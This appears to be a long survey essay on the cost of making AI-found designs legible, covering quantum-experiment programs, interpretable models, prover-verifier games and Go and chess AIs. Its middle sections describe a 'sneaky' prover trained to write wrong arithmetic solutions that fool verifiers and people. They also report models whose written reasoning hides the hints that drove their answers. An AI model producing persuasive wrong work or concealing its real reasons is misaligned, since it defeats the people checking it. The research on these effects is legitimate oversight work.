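The physicist Mario Krenn's group uses computers to design quantum optics experiments. These experiments combine sources of paired photons so that the photons reach the detectors in a chosen joint state. A conventional search finds one arrangement for one state. The computing time rises steeply with the number of photons, and physicists still have to work out what the arrangements have in common.

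Arlt, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Designing Quantum Experiments with Language Models*, searched instead for a short Python program that generates the experimental arrangement for a quantum state of any size in a family. They compare this to drawing polygons. Instructions for a heptagon produce only a heptagon, but a program that draws a side and turns by 360/N degrees, repeated N times, can produce any regular polygon and shows what all regular polygons have in common.

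Computing the state an arrangement produces is easy, but finding an arrangement that produces a given state is hard. The researchers therefore generated random programs, computed the first three states each one produces, and trained a language model on 56 million such examples to recover the program from the states. They gave the model 20 families of states that physicists already found interesting. For each family, it wrote between 800 and 2,500 programs, and the researchers simulated the results at the three sizes they had supplied and at two larger ones.

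For six families, the best program was right at all five sizes. Physicists already had general rules for four of these families, but the rules for the other two were new. For another six families, the best program was right at the three sizes supplied and wrong after that. For the remaining eight, no program was right at all three supplied sizes.

A program that works for five sizes may not work for every size, but a physicist can read it, find the building block it repeats and work out whether the pattern has to continue. That would be much harder with five separate diagrams. The wrong programs were just as readable. One of them, for a family called the Dyck 1 states, began to leave out parts of the state at the fourth size, and its arrangements included crystals that contributed nothing.

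For the eight families where the search failed completely, insisting on a general program would leave a laboratory that needed just one state with nothing to build, even if an ordinary search could find an arrangement for it. Arlt and colleagues could not tell whether those programs were too hard for their model to find or whether no general rule exists with the photons allowed. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in 2026. When Gragera Garcés (2026) reported on it in *Meta-design* that April, nobody had yet built the new arrangements from the successful searches in a laboratory.

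### Rudin's argument that the tax can be close to zero

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that interpretable models are often as accurate as opaque ones when they make predictions from structured data, meaning tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as age or number of previous arrests. She reasons that many different models usually fit such data about equally well, so at least one of them is likely to be simple enough to read. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she objects to using an opaque model in courts or hospitals and explaining it afterwards, and urges people to build interpretable models instead. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) doubts that high-stakes decisions ever require a black box, and says that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model.

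Some recent evidence supports Rudin. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared opaque models with an explainable boosting machine, which adds up separate contributions from the inputs so that a doctor can see how much, say, a patient's age added to the result. The explainable model scored 0.8430, while four opaque models scored between 0.8430 and 0.8440. It also took a tenth of a second to assess 88,413 people, while the best of those opaque models needed more than 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

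The best reply is that these results depend on what the columns record. If people have already chosen to record the things that matter, a simple model can be enough. When the useful patterns are combinations that nobody has named, a readable model has fewer useful inputs. *XNNTab* (2025) gives some evidence for this even within tables. It describes a neural network that learns its own features from the columns and is designed to make them interpretable. The network beat the fully interpretable models on nearly all the datasets tested. XGBoost, an opaque method that combines many decision trees, did slightly better than the network on three of them.

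Models that match opaque ones in accuracy may be only partly understandable. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) tested a method that bases each prediction on similar past cases and shows how much weight each case received. Across 55 datasets, its accuracy was 82.87%, against 83.33% for the best version of the opaque model it was built on, a difference that was not statistically significant. But that opaque model determines which cases count as similar. A loan applicant could learn which earlier borrowers influenced a decision without learning why the system considered them similar.

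Rudin's argument also has little bearing on designs that aren't predictions from a table. For 14 of Krenn's 20 families, the search found no readable program that kept working, and the cardiovascular results give no reason to think that trying harder would produce one.

Readable models can take more time to produce, even when they are no less accurate. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that the methods designed to produce especially compact models took significantly longer to train. For sorting cases into two classes, no method was reliably the best, and a dataset's characteristics did not help to predict which method would be. A team that wants a readable classifier may therefore have to build several before it knows whether it is giving up any accuracy. The extra work and delay are usually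 minor compared with the harm of a wrong decision about bail or surgery.

### Readable code that nobody can explain

Requiring a readable form works less well as programs get longer. FunSearch wrote functions of up to 10 or 20 lines, but AlphaEvolve, less than two years later, could develop programs of several hundred lines with many interacting parts. A rule that accepts any Python program would allow both. A limit on length would help, but even a few lines can be hard to understand, as c14 showed.

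Readable programs can also contain parts that do nothing. Herrmann and Pallez found that they could delete about ten lines of c12 because those lines never affect where an item goes. A reviewer who assumed every line had a purpose would look for reasons that don't exist.

Comments in the code can be easy to read but wrong, too. Herrmann and Pallez also studied a bin-packing rule from Evolution of Heuristics, a system in which a language model writes a description of each idea along with the code. A comment in that rule describes one line as a penalty on large bins, but the line does the opposite. It adds 0.5 to the score of any bin whose free space is more than four times the size of the item, and the item goes to the bin with the highest score. For an item of 20 units, a bin with 81 units free scores about 2.73, while one with 79 scores about 2.24.

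If FunSearch's bin-packing rules had taught people something, later researchers would probably have used it. By October 2025, 744 papers had cited the FunSearch paper and 91 of them mentioned bin packing, but Herrmann and Pallez found none that built on the ideas in the rules. Researchers in the field had instead kept using language models to generate new rules.

A design can be short, correct and free of misleading comments, and still work for reasons that nobody knows. Shellsort is an old method that first sorts items far apart in a list, then repeats this with smaller gaps until the gap is one. Any series of gaps that ends in one will sort the list, but some series are much faster than others. Liu (2026), in *A New Gap Sequence for Shellsort*, had a machine search for programs that generate the gaps, limiting them to 32 statements and favoring shorter programs. Five separate searches produced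 the same kind of rule, in which each gap is about 2.2 to 2.4 times the one before.

A second search then adjusted the start of the best series, changing gaps of 111, 260 and 607 to 116, 300 and 585. This reduced the number of operations by about 0.3% on separate test lists. On lists of 10 million to 100 million items, the final series needed almost 0.1% fewer operations than the two best older ones. Anyone can read the list of gaps, and a programmer can use it without risking a wrongly sorted result. Liu also proves a limit on how slow the method can get on very long lists, after adding some extra gaps too large to matter in practice. But the proof works equally well with the old and new gaps, so it can't explain why a gap of 300 is better than one of 260.

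## Solving first and translating afterwards: experiments that measure the tax

When a search is limited to readable forms, one system must both find a good design and make it legible. Developers can instead split the work, so that one system finds the best answer it can in any form and another rewrites that answer so a person can check it. Researchers have compared the two arrangements using language models that solve school arithmetic problems. These solutions are simpler than a sorting routine that millions of programs reuse, but the experiments measure how much accuracy a model loses when its solutions must also be easy to check.

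### The prover-verifier game

Kirchner and colleagues trained two models, a large prover and a much smaller verifier. The verifier sees only the problem and one proposed solution, and learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. The prover plays two roles. In the helpful role, it is rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and in the sneaky role, for incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly.

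The game aims at the paper's two conditions for legibility, completeness and soundness. If x is a problem, h(x) the helpful prover's solution, s(x) a solution from any prover of the same kind and v the verifier's score from 0 to 1, they can be written as:

```
Completeness: for every x, h(x) is correct and v(x, h(x)) = 1
Soundness:    for every s and every x, if s(x) is incorrect, v(x, s(x)) = 0
```

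In the theoretical version of the game, a prover always earns more for a solution that suits its role than for one that doesn't, and among those that suit its role, it earns more for the more convincing ones. The verifier loses whenever its score differs from the truth. Kirchner and colleagues prove that if the verifier commits to a strategy first and the provers then respond as well as they can, the game is in equilibrium exactly when both conditions hold. Soundness is necessary because if the verifier gave any credit to a wrong solution, the sneaky prover would gain by switching to it, and the game would not be in equilibrium. But the proof assumes that provers can write any solution, which real language models can't, and nothing guarantees that training will reach the equilibrium.

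The reward in the main experiments also departs from the theory. The prover writes a batch of solutions to each problem, and the researchers subtract the batch's average score from each one. A solution with an above-average score earns what is left if it suits the role, and loses the same amount if it doesn't. All other solutions get −1. For an invented batch of four, the rewards would be:

| Solution | Score relative to average | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
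|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, convincing | +0.8 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Incorrect, convincing | +0.3 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| Correct, unconvincing | −0.4 | −1 | −1 |
| Incorrect, unconvincing | −0.7 | −1 | −1 |

The helpful prover is penalized less for a convincing wrong solution than for an unconvincing correct one. Kirchner and colleagues chose this reward because training went worse with one that put correctness first. They suspect that the two provers quickly developed different styles under the correctness-first reward, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning to find mistakes. Putting persuasion first may explain some of the accuracy that the legible solutions lost, though the experiments don't isolate its effect.

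In each round of training, the researchers train a new verifier on correct and incorrect solutions from earlier rounds, then train the prover against it. The new verifier's training data includes tricks that worked before, so the sneaky prover has to find new ones. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. In the third round, the sneaky prover multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three and did the rest correctly, which gave the father's age as 75 instead of 45.

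### How well people could check the solutions

For comparison, the researchers trained the prover only to get the right answer. Its solutions grew longer because it solved each question in several ways. Late in training, they became largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right.

Kirchner and colleagues then collected 15,983 judgements from 75 contractors on whether solutions were valid. The contractors had 45 seconds for each solution and could not use a calculator or scratch paper. Each saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions, so guessing would have been right about half the time. They received no feedback on their accuracy and worked for at most four hours. The researchers left out four contractors who did no better than chance.

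According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people checking highly optimised solutions were slower and made nearly twice as many errors as they did on less optimised ones. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not reliably solve, which is where a human check would be most useful. Checking time was limited, which counts against long solutions, so the study measures how well people can check a solution quickly. A reader with ten minutes might have done much better.

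Solutions from the prover-verifier game became easier for people to judge from round to round. By the end they were as legible as those of the starting model, and more of them were correct. According to OpenAI, accuracy improved half as much as it did with training for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracies as 60% for the game and 80% for correctness alone, which would put the starting model at about 40%. The legibility tax in this experiment was therefore about 20 correct answers in every 100.

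The evidence on deceptive solutions is weaker. In a pilot study, ten contractors became worse at catching the sneaky prover's mistakes as the rounds went on. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected the result. If the finding is right, training a model to write checkable solutions also teaches it to write wrong ones that people miss, because the helpful and sneaky provers are one model with different instructions.

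The results also depend on the verifier. Training worked when the verifier had initially been trained with about a thousandth of the computing used for the prover. With a ten-thousandth, the prover produced repetitive nonsense. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out poor tuning in these two cases, but they suggest a reason for each. A very weak verifier may be unable to check the work, and a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier much like itself. The 20-point figure is therefore specific to one pair of models and one set of problems.

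### A separate translator

Kirchner and colleagues thought their figure might be too pessimistic because they had used one text for two purposes. Language models solve problems more accurately when they first write out their working, called a chain of thought. In the game, this working also had to be the solution that people checked. The researchers suggested letting one model work in whatever way gave the best answers and training a second to make the result legible.

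Kim and Lee first trained a solver only to give correct answers, then stopped changing it. A translator received the problem and the solver's solution, and rewrote the solution. In its "faithful" role, the translator was rewarded for a convincing version that ended in the solver's answer. In its "sneaky" role, it also received the correct answer and had to argue for a wrong one. A small verifier scored both kinds of translation.

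They also changed the definition of completeness. The verifier now has to accept every correct solution that the translator writes, but the translator doesn't have to be right about every problem:

```
Completeness: for every x, if the translation is correct, its score is 1
```

This leaves correctness to the solver. The translator has to meet a separate condition, which is to keep the solver's answer. Kim and Lee prove that their game is in equilibrium exactly when the translator always does so and the verifier is complete and sound.

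They tested the models on 1,024 problems:

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| Their version of the original game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's final answer 99.8% of the time, so it changed about two answers. Accuracy fell by one problem in 1,024.

The original game gives users a less accurate model for as long as they use it. A translator avoids that loss but adds work, since someone has to train a second model and run it on every answer that people want to check. Users can act on the solver's answer at once and read the translation later, or wait for the translation before acting. Either way, the answer is as good as the solver can make it. This is the best experimental support for treating the legibility tax as a separate burden, mainly a delay, that comes after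 the answer.

*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* proposes measuring a loss of performance by the additional computing needed to make it up, which puts it on the same scale as the extra work of translation. If a model always has to write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. Kim and Lee's translator is the same size as their solver, so a translation as long as the original roughly doubles the computing, which is also a tax of about 100%. Shorter translations need less computing, and answers that nobody needs to check need no extra computing.

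But the gap between 56.9% and 22.3% probably exaggerates the benefit. Kim and Lee used different models, prompts and training methods from the original experiment, in which the game lowered scores by 20 points rather than 35. They also gave the translator eight rounds but stopped their version of the original game after four, because the sneaky prover could no longer catch up with the helpful one.

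A more important difference is that the translator could read the solver's working, whereas the prover in the joint game had to write a checkable solution straight away. Kim and Lee name the missing chain of thought as another possible main cause of the tax. Letting the joint prover work privately before it writes its solution would test this. If its accuracy recovered, the tax would have come from using the same text for working and presentation. That result would still favour solving first and presenting afterwards, but a single model could do both.

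The experiment also doesn't show whether people can check the translations. Kim and Lee did no human study, and they describe the improvement in legibility only from samples, which became shorter and more structured. This matters most for the 43% of problems that the solver got wrong. The translator kept nearly all of those wrong answers, as intended, so those translations needed to make the mistakes easy to find. A translator that made every faulty solution persuasive would score just as well on accuracy and on keeping the answer. Kim and Lee note in their proof that when the solver is wrong, the faithful translator's task is also to trick the verifier. The reward they used in practice penalises the most convincing translations of wrong answers, but it penalises unconvincing ones more.

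Both experiments used school arithmetic problems with known answers, which the training requires. No answer key exists for a new circuit or theorem, although a simulator or proof checker could sometimes take its place.

### Justifying an answer and explaining how it was reached

Kim and Lee use "faithful" to mean only that the final answers match, which is much less than a faithful explanation of a design requires. They also instruct the translator to keep the solver's reasoning, but the reward depends only on the answer.

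One of their samples shows how much this allows. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the problem asks for the total. The solver multiplied 42 by 3 to get 126, then added 42 to get 168. The translator's version from the eighth round works out 42 and 126, leaves out the addition, and gives the answer as 168. Before training, the translator had included the addition. The sneaky translation from the eighth round contains the same two steps but gives the answer as 126. A reader has to do the missing addition to tell which answer is right. This is a single sample, but it is one of the successes in the 99.8% figure.

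Even a complete and correct translation may justify an answer without showing how it was found. If a student guesses that 91 is not prime and then finds that it equals 7 times 13, the multiplication proves the answer but played no part in the guess. Several studies from 2026 indicate that what language models write often differs in this way from how they reached their answers.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, added misleading hints, such as a professor's supposed opinion, to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases in which the hint changed the answer. Across 12 models, the written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases, depending on the model. In an earlier test, Anthropic researchers found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

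A model can also leave out its reasons when it turns its working into a final answer, which is the step that a translator performs. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a model had followed a misleading hint. In 55.4% of them, the working contained words related to the hint and the final answer did not. The reverse happened in 0.5%. Young searched for keywords such as "pattern" and "source", which can appear for other reasons, and the working is usually much longer than the answer, so the true share may well differ. But the imbalance is so large that keyword errors are unlikely to explain all of it.

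Reading the original working instead of a translation helps only if the working shows how the model reached its answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity. On questions that mostly need recall, the classifiers could predict the answer well before the text revealed it. Much of the apparent reasoning therefore came after the model had settled on an answer. On graduate-level science questions, the answer became predictable from DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning at nearly the same rate as from its internal activity. The text seems more informative when the model needs it to solve the problem.

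In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) changed models' decisions about whether to use a software tool by altering the models' internal activity. The text the models then generated often gave reasons for the new decision, although the researchers had caused it.

Even when a model's written steps affect its answer, they can still be hard to interpret. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) had a model continue its solution 50 times from each step, to see how much that step changed the chance of reaching the same final answer. In one geometry solution, two steps read almost alike, both suggesting there might be an earlier mistake, but one made no difference while the other raised that chance from about 52% to 94%. In the main test, fewer than 2% of steps had a substantial effect. The researchers trained models to pick out those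 steps from the text, but on correct solutions these models reached only 10% to 20% of the score the researchers estimated was achievable.

Du and colleagues also point out that a step can be logically necessary yet have no effect on the chance of success, because the model would have reached it anyway. A justification has to include that step, but an explanation of why the model succeeded on this problem, when it might have failed, could leave it out.

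Training can narrow the gap, by some measures. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) found that training only for correctness lowered an automated legibility score by 2.1 points, while training for faithfulness raised it by 1.5. The drop is small but agrees with what Kirchner's contractors experienced. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that such methods improve particular stand-ins for faithfulness, and the gains may not carry over to other measures.

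More accurate models also tend to produce reasoning that is less useful to others, though there are large exceptions. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave weak models part of the reasoning from 12 stronger ones and measured how often the weak models could finish the problem. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate of the 12, ranked second to last on this measure, while Kimi-K2-Thinking, also among the most accurate, ranked first. The study left out the leading commercial models because they provide only summaries of their reasoning, so people who use those models are already reading translations that they cannot compare with the original.

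### When a justification is enough

Someone who only wants to know how many books the library lent needs a valid argument that the answer is 168, whether or not the solver used it. The same is true of a proof for anyone who only needs to know that the theorem is true. For these uses, a translator that writes complete, checkable arguments would meet a requirement that results be understandable before use, with only its running time as a delay. It might do this for more results than human experts could study.

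A program is different because people keep using it on new inputs. Suppose a translator rewrites an opaque program as a readable one, the opaque one stays in use, and the two agree on 99.8% of test inputs. A reader may easily understand the readable version and still not know what the program in use does on the other 0.2%. Herrmann and Pallez's summary of c12 left a larger gap of this kind.

The developers could avoid the problem by using the readable program instead of the original. The explanation would then describe the code that is running, and they could measure any loss by timing both versions and comparing their results. If the readable version is worse, they face the original choice again, but they know how large the loss is.

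They could also keep the original and prove that both programs always give the same output. The readable version would then reliably show what the original returns, but not how much time or memory it needs, and for AlphaDev's sorting routines, speed was harder to determine than output.

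## Superhuman moves in Go and chess: recovering the reasons

A translator can turn an arithmetic solution into steps that people can check, but nobody has done the same for a program that plays Go or chess better than any person. Everyone can see the program's moves, and its victories show that they are strong, but they come without reasons. Board games are a good place to see what retrospective explanation achieves, because players have had about ten years and a strong motive to work out the reasons, and databases hold their games from before and after programs surpassed them.

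### Move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. Early in the game, they mostly play on the third and fourth lines from the edge. A stone on the third line secures territory along the side, while one on the fourth gives up some of that territory for influence over the centre.

In March 2016 AlphaGo won four of five games against Lee Sedol, a former world champion. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line, diagonally next to one of Lee's stones on the fourth. This move, called a shoulder hit, presses the opponent's stone down towards the edge. It is standard against a stone on the third line, but players had learned that using it against one on the fourth lets the opponent take too much territory along the side.

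A contributor to *what was so great about move 37* recalls that Michael Redmond, a professional commentating in English, at first moved the stone on his display board to where he thought it belonged. Bailey (2017) reports in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that commentators called move 37 "beautiful" and "creative" once they were over their shock, and that Lee spent 15 minutes on his reply. DeepMind said that AlphaGo's model of human play had put the chance of a person choosing the move at about one in 10,000.

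Those reactions convey how strange the move looked, but they don't explain it. Later analysis mostly confirmed that it was good. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) analyzed the game with KataGo, a newer open-source program, which would have made one other exchange of moves before playing the same shoulder hit. This suggests that AlphaGo's timing was slightly off. The two programs' agreement on the shoulder hit means that the move is very probably strong, but it doesn't explain why.

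The reasons for a move in Go are hard to state. Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 called the game's principles "more qualitative and mysterious than in chess". Even experts who try to explain a move sometimes only say whether it was good. In *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo*, a professional's commentary on games that AlphaGo played against itself, Fan asked two leading Chinese players about one odd exchange. They replied that it was unusual but didn't lose anything.

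Some of AlphaGo's moves had no good reason behind them. Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match* describes mistakes by the version that had beaten Fan a few months before the Lee match, including cautious moves that today's programs rate as inefficient. A commentator who assumed every AlphaGo move was deep could have invented a clever purpose for a weak one.

### Seventy years of professional moves

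Explaining one famous move would reveal little about whether players had learned from the machines. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, studied 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They had KataGo simulate 10,000 patterns of play for each move, 58 billion in all, to compare the player's choice with its own. Each move scored 100 minus the percentage points of winning chance it gave up relative to KataGo's choice. If KataGo's choice led to a 55% chance of winning and the player's to 52%, the player's move scored 97.

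The scores were nearly flat for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. The researchers also identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence not found in any earlier game in the database. After AlphaGo, this move tended to come earlier.

Moves that broke with precedent also became better. Before AlphaGo, they scored 0.61 points lower on average than familiar moves. Afterwards the difference was 0.09, because familiar moves had improved by 0.60 points and new ones by 1.11.

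Shin and colleagues tested whether players had improved simply by memorising the machines' moves. When they removed the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's first choice, the rest still showed a similar improvement. Players' replies also improved when an opponent had just departed from KataGo's recommendations, where a memorised sequence would not help. Moves 21 to 50 improved too, although 99% of games no longer matched any earlier game by move 21.

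These tests rule out only the crudest kind of copying. Go programs display several good moves for a position, so a player who had memorised the second-best would count as having disagreed with the machine. The improvement in moves 21 to 50 is harder to attribute to memorisation, although a familiar pattern in one corner can turn up on a board that is otherwise new. The study also compares periods rather than players who did and didn't use the programs, and it says only that AI "may have" caused the change.

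### Moves alone, or moves with evaluations

For more than a year after Lee's defeat, professionals could study AlphaGo's moves but not its evaluations of them, because DeepMind didn't release the program. Leela Zero, an open-source program released on 25 October 2017, listed several candidate moves for any position, along with the chance of winning after each and the predicted sequence of replies.

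Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals from 2014 to 2020. They used the interval between AlphaGo's victory and Leela Zero's release to separate the effects of the two events. The average move gave up 3.5 percentage points of winning chance compared with Leela Zero's choice. That loss barely shrank after the victory but shrank markedly after the release. The gains came in each player's first 50 moves. From the 51st move to the 140th, professionals played no better than before AlphaGo.

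South Korean conscripts provided a comparison group, because male players must do 18 to 24 months of military service, during which they have little access to powerful computers. The conscripts' results stayed flat in all but one month, while those of players with access to the programs improved.

However, conscripts could also enter a tournament at most once a month, so they had less practice of every kind. The public had seen at most a few hundred of AlphaGo's games, while Leela Zero could analyse any position, including a player's own mistakes, as often as the player liked. Professionals gained evaluations, many more examples and personal feedback at the same time, so the study can't separate their effects.

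Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result with different data in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, which studied the openings of 24,973 games from 2015 to 2019. They date the change from February 2017, when an earlier public program, Leela, adopted methods like AlphaGo's. Before then, each of a player's first 15 moves gave up an average of 2.47 percentage points. Afterwards, that average fell by about 0.76 points, or roughly 30%.

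Choi and colleagues date the improvement from the release of Leela, while Shin, Kim and Kim date it from the release of Leela Zero eight months later. Choi and colleagues estimate that the gain was only about 0.22 points in the first quarter after Leela's release and grew by about 0.12 each quarter. This slow start would explain why Shin, Kim and Kim saw little improvement before October. Neither study found much improvement in the months when players had only AlphaGo's games to learn from.

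Other comparisons suggest that the programs caused the improvement. Players under 27 improved more than older ones, and Chinese and Korean players improved more than Japanese players, who had shown less interest in AlphaGo. The 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a much weaker program, made no difference, so having a machine to practise against was not enough.

On this evidence, players improved because of the evaluations and search lines, and seeing superhuman moves did little by itself. Shin, Kim and Kim describe what Leela Zero revealed as the AI's "reasoning processes", which overstates it. A winning chance of 54% and a list of likely replies give a player the program's forecast, but not the feature of the position that makes one move better than another. Choi and colleagues make the more modest claim that the program gives feedback on whether a choice was good but doesn't explain why.

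They quote Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player in 2020, who recalled that professionals used to replay games together and discuss which moves were mistakes. He said that the programs had made this "almost meaningless". If a program shows the winning chance falling from 60% to 40% after a move, the player knows the move was an error and can go straight to the next one. In the games that Choi and colleagues studied, moves that lowered the winning chance by ten percentage points or more became about a third less common. The old discussions were slower and often wrong, but they made players give each other reasons.

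The best players have moved somewhat closer to the machines' level. Lantz reports in *go lives* that Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo in two out of three games in 2026, when given a head start worth roughly one extra move.

### Fewer ways to open

Learning from the same source has made professionals play more alike. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, examined nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021. They counted corner patterns, the standard sequences players use to start dividing up a corner, and defined each by its first eight moves. Generations of players had refined these patterns to give both sides an equal result.

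For 15 years, the four most popular corner patterns made up 8% to 13% of all those played. After the programs appeared, the share of the top four rose to 37%. The chance that two randomly chosen corners followed the same pattern, a standard measure of concentration, rose from about one in 200 to one in 20. The pattern that became most popular had almost never been played before 2017, and it soon made up 18.7% of the total.

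This is compatible with the finding that play became more novel, because the two studies measured different things. One tracked how soon a whole game departed from every earlier game, and the other how often players used the same eight moves in a corner. Professionals can choose from a smaller set of corner patterns and still reach an unfamiliar board sooner, especially when the patterns are new.

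The strongest players converged most on the same opening patterns. By 2021 the ten most common patterns made up 66.8% of those played by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6% of those played by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues suggest that top players better understand why the machine's patterns work, but they didn't test this. Top players may also spend more time with the programs or have more to lose from an inferior opening.

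If players adopt a pattern because a program gives it a high chance of winning, they inherit any error in that estimate. Even superhuman Go programs have hidden weaknesses, and because so many professionals rely on the same evaluations, fewer are likely to be playing other patterns when someone discovers an error.

### Extracting concepts from AlphaZero

Programs output winning chances and search lines, and researchers have also looked inside the network for the ideas that produce them. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess entirely by playing against itself. But McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* that its network represents many concepts that human players use.

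In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched the same network for concepts that people don't already have. They collected positions on which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed, because such positions probably call for something the program learned near the end of its training. For each position, AlphaZero's search supplied the line of play it rated highest and several lower-rated lines.

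As the network processes a position, it produces thousands of internal numbers. The researchers represented a concept as a list of weights, one for each of these numbers, and looked for weights that distinguish the best line from the others:

```
make   |v1| + |v2| + ... + |vn|   as small as possible
so that   v · z(best, t)  ≥  v · z(inferior, t)   for every step t
```

In this formula, v is the list of weights, z is the list of internal numbers after t moves, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Suppose there were only three internal numbers, and at some step they were 0.3, 0.9 and 0.5 on the best line and 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5 on an inferior one. The weights 0, 1, 0 give totals of 0.9 and 0.2, so they meet the condition. Keeping the sum of the weights small leaves most of them at zero, so the totals depend on only a few internal numbers. Setting every weight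 to zero would also satisfy the formula, so that answer has to be excluded. When a good plan works by preventing something, the inequality is reversed.

This produced many candidates, including familiar ideas and some that fitted only one position. The researchers applied two filters. One tested whether a concept could be taught to an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the concept's example positions. They trained the early version on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. It learned faster from these than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates, mostly because no early version met the 20% threshold.

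To test for novelty, they recorded the network's internal numbers on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from games by grandmasters, the holders of chess's highest title. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its weights more accurately from AlphaZero's positions than from the grandmasters'. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates. Because the filter compares games rather than players' knowledge, it could keep an idea that grandmasters already understand but that rarely comes up in their play.

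### Four grandmasters and about a hundred puzzles

The researchers then tried to teach the concepts to four of the world's leading players: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each round of testing. The players first chose moves in one set of positions, then saw AlphaZero's preferred lines for those positions, and finally chose moves in a new set that illustrated the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

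The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), gives the number of correct answers:

| Grandmaster | Before seeing AlphaZero's lines | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (44% in the preprint) |

(The preprint's 44% corresponds to 7 of 16, while 7 of 15 is 47%.)

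Every grandmaster improved, though the fourth gained only one puzzle, and the combined score rose from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small. If each concept counts as one observation, eight rises, three ties and two falls with a net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain is still more than twice that, but the researchers call the study only a proof of concept.

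A bigger weakness is the lack of a control group. The researchers divided the puzzles between the rounds at random, but with so few puzzles, the later ones may have been easier by chance. They also acknowledge that seeing AlphaZero's lines may have primed the players to look for strange moves in general. To test whether the particular concepts mattered, a second group could have studied AlphaZero's lines for unrelated concepts before taking the same final test.

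"Correct" also meant only that the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move. A player could score by guessing which move a machine would play, or lose a point by choosing a sound alternative. In the final round, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but then played something else.

One grandmaster went from none out of four to two out of four on a concept that combines placing one's own pieces better with restricting the opponent's. In one of the practice puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good central square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, where Black would attack it with a pawn, and then brought it back to the same central square. This takes an extra move but draws a pawn away from the shelter around Black's king. After seeing the line, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever as it provokes h6", meaning the pawn's advance to the h6 square.

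The grandmaster did not learn another concept, which involves gaining space on the board even if that means staying a pawn behind. In the first round, the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move but missed a quiet queen move that was part of its plan. After seeing the full line, the grandmaster called it convincing. In the final round, AlphaZero again left the lost pawn alone and advanced a different one. The grandmaster considered that advance but rejected it because Black could bring up a rook and stay a pawn ahead. In AlphaZero's line, that rook ends up badly placed. The grandmaster had found the right move before the lesson but missed it afterwards, despite being able to describe the general idea. Schut and colleagues suggest that people give material and the king's safety more weight than AlphaZero does, and might need more examples.

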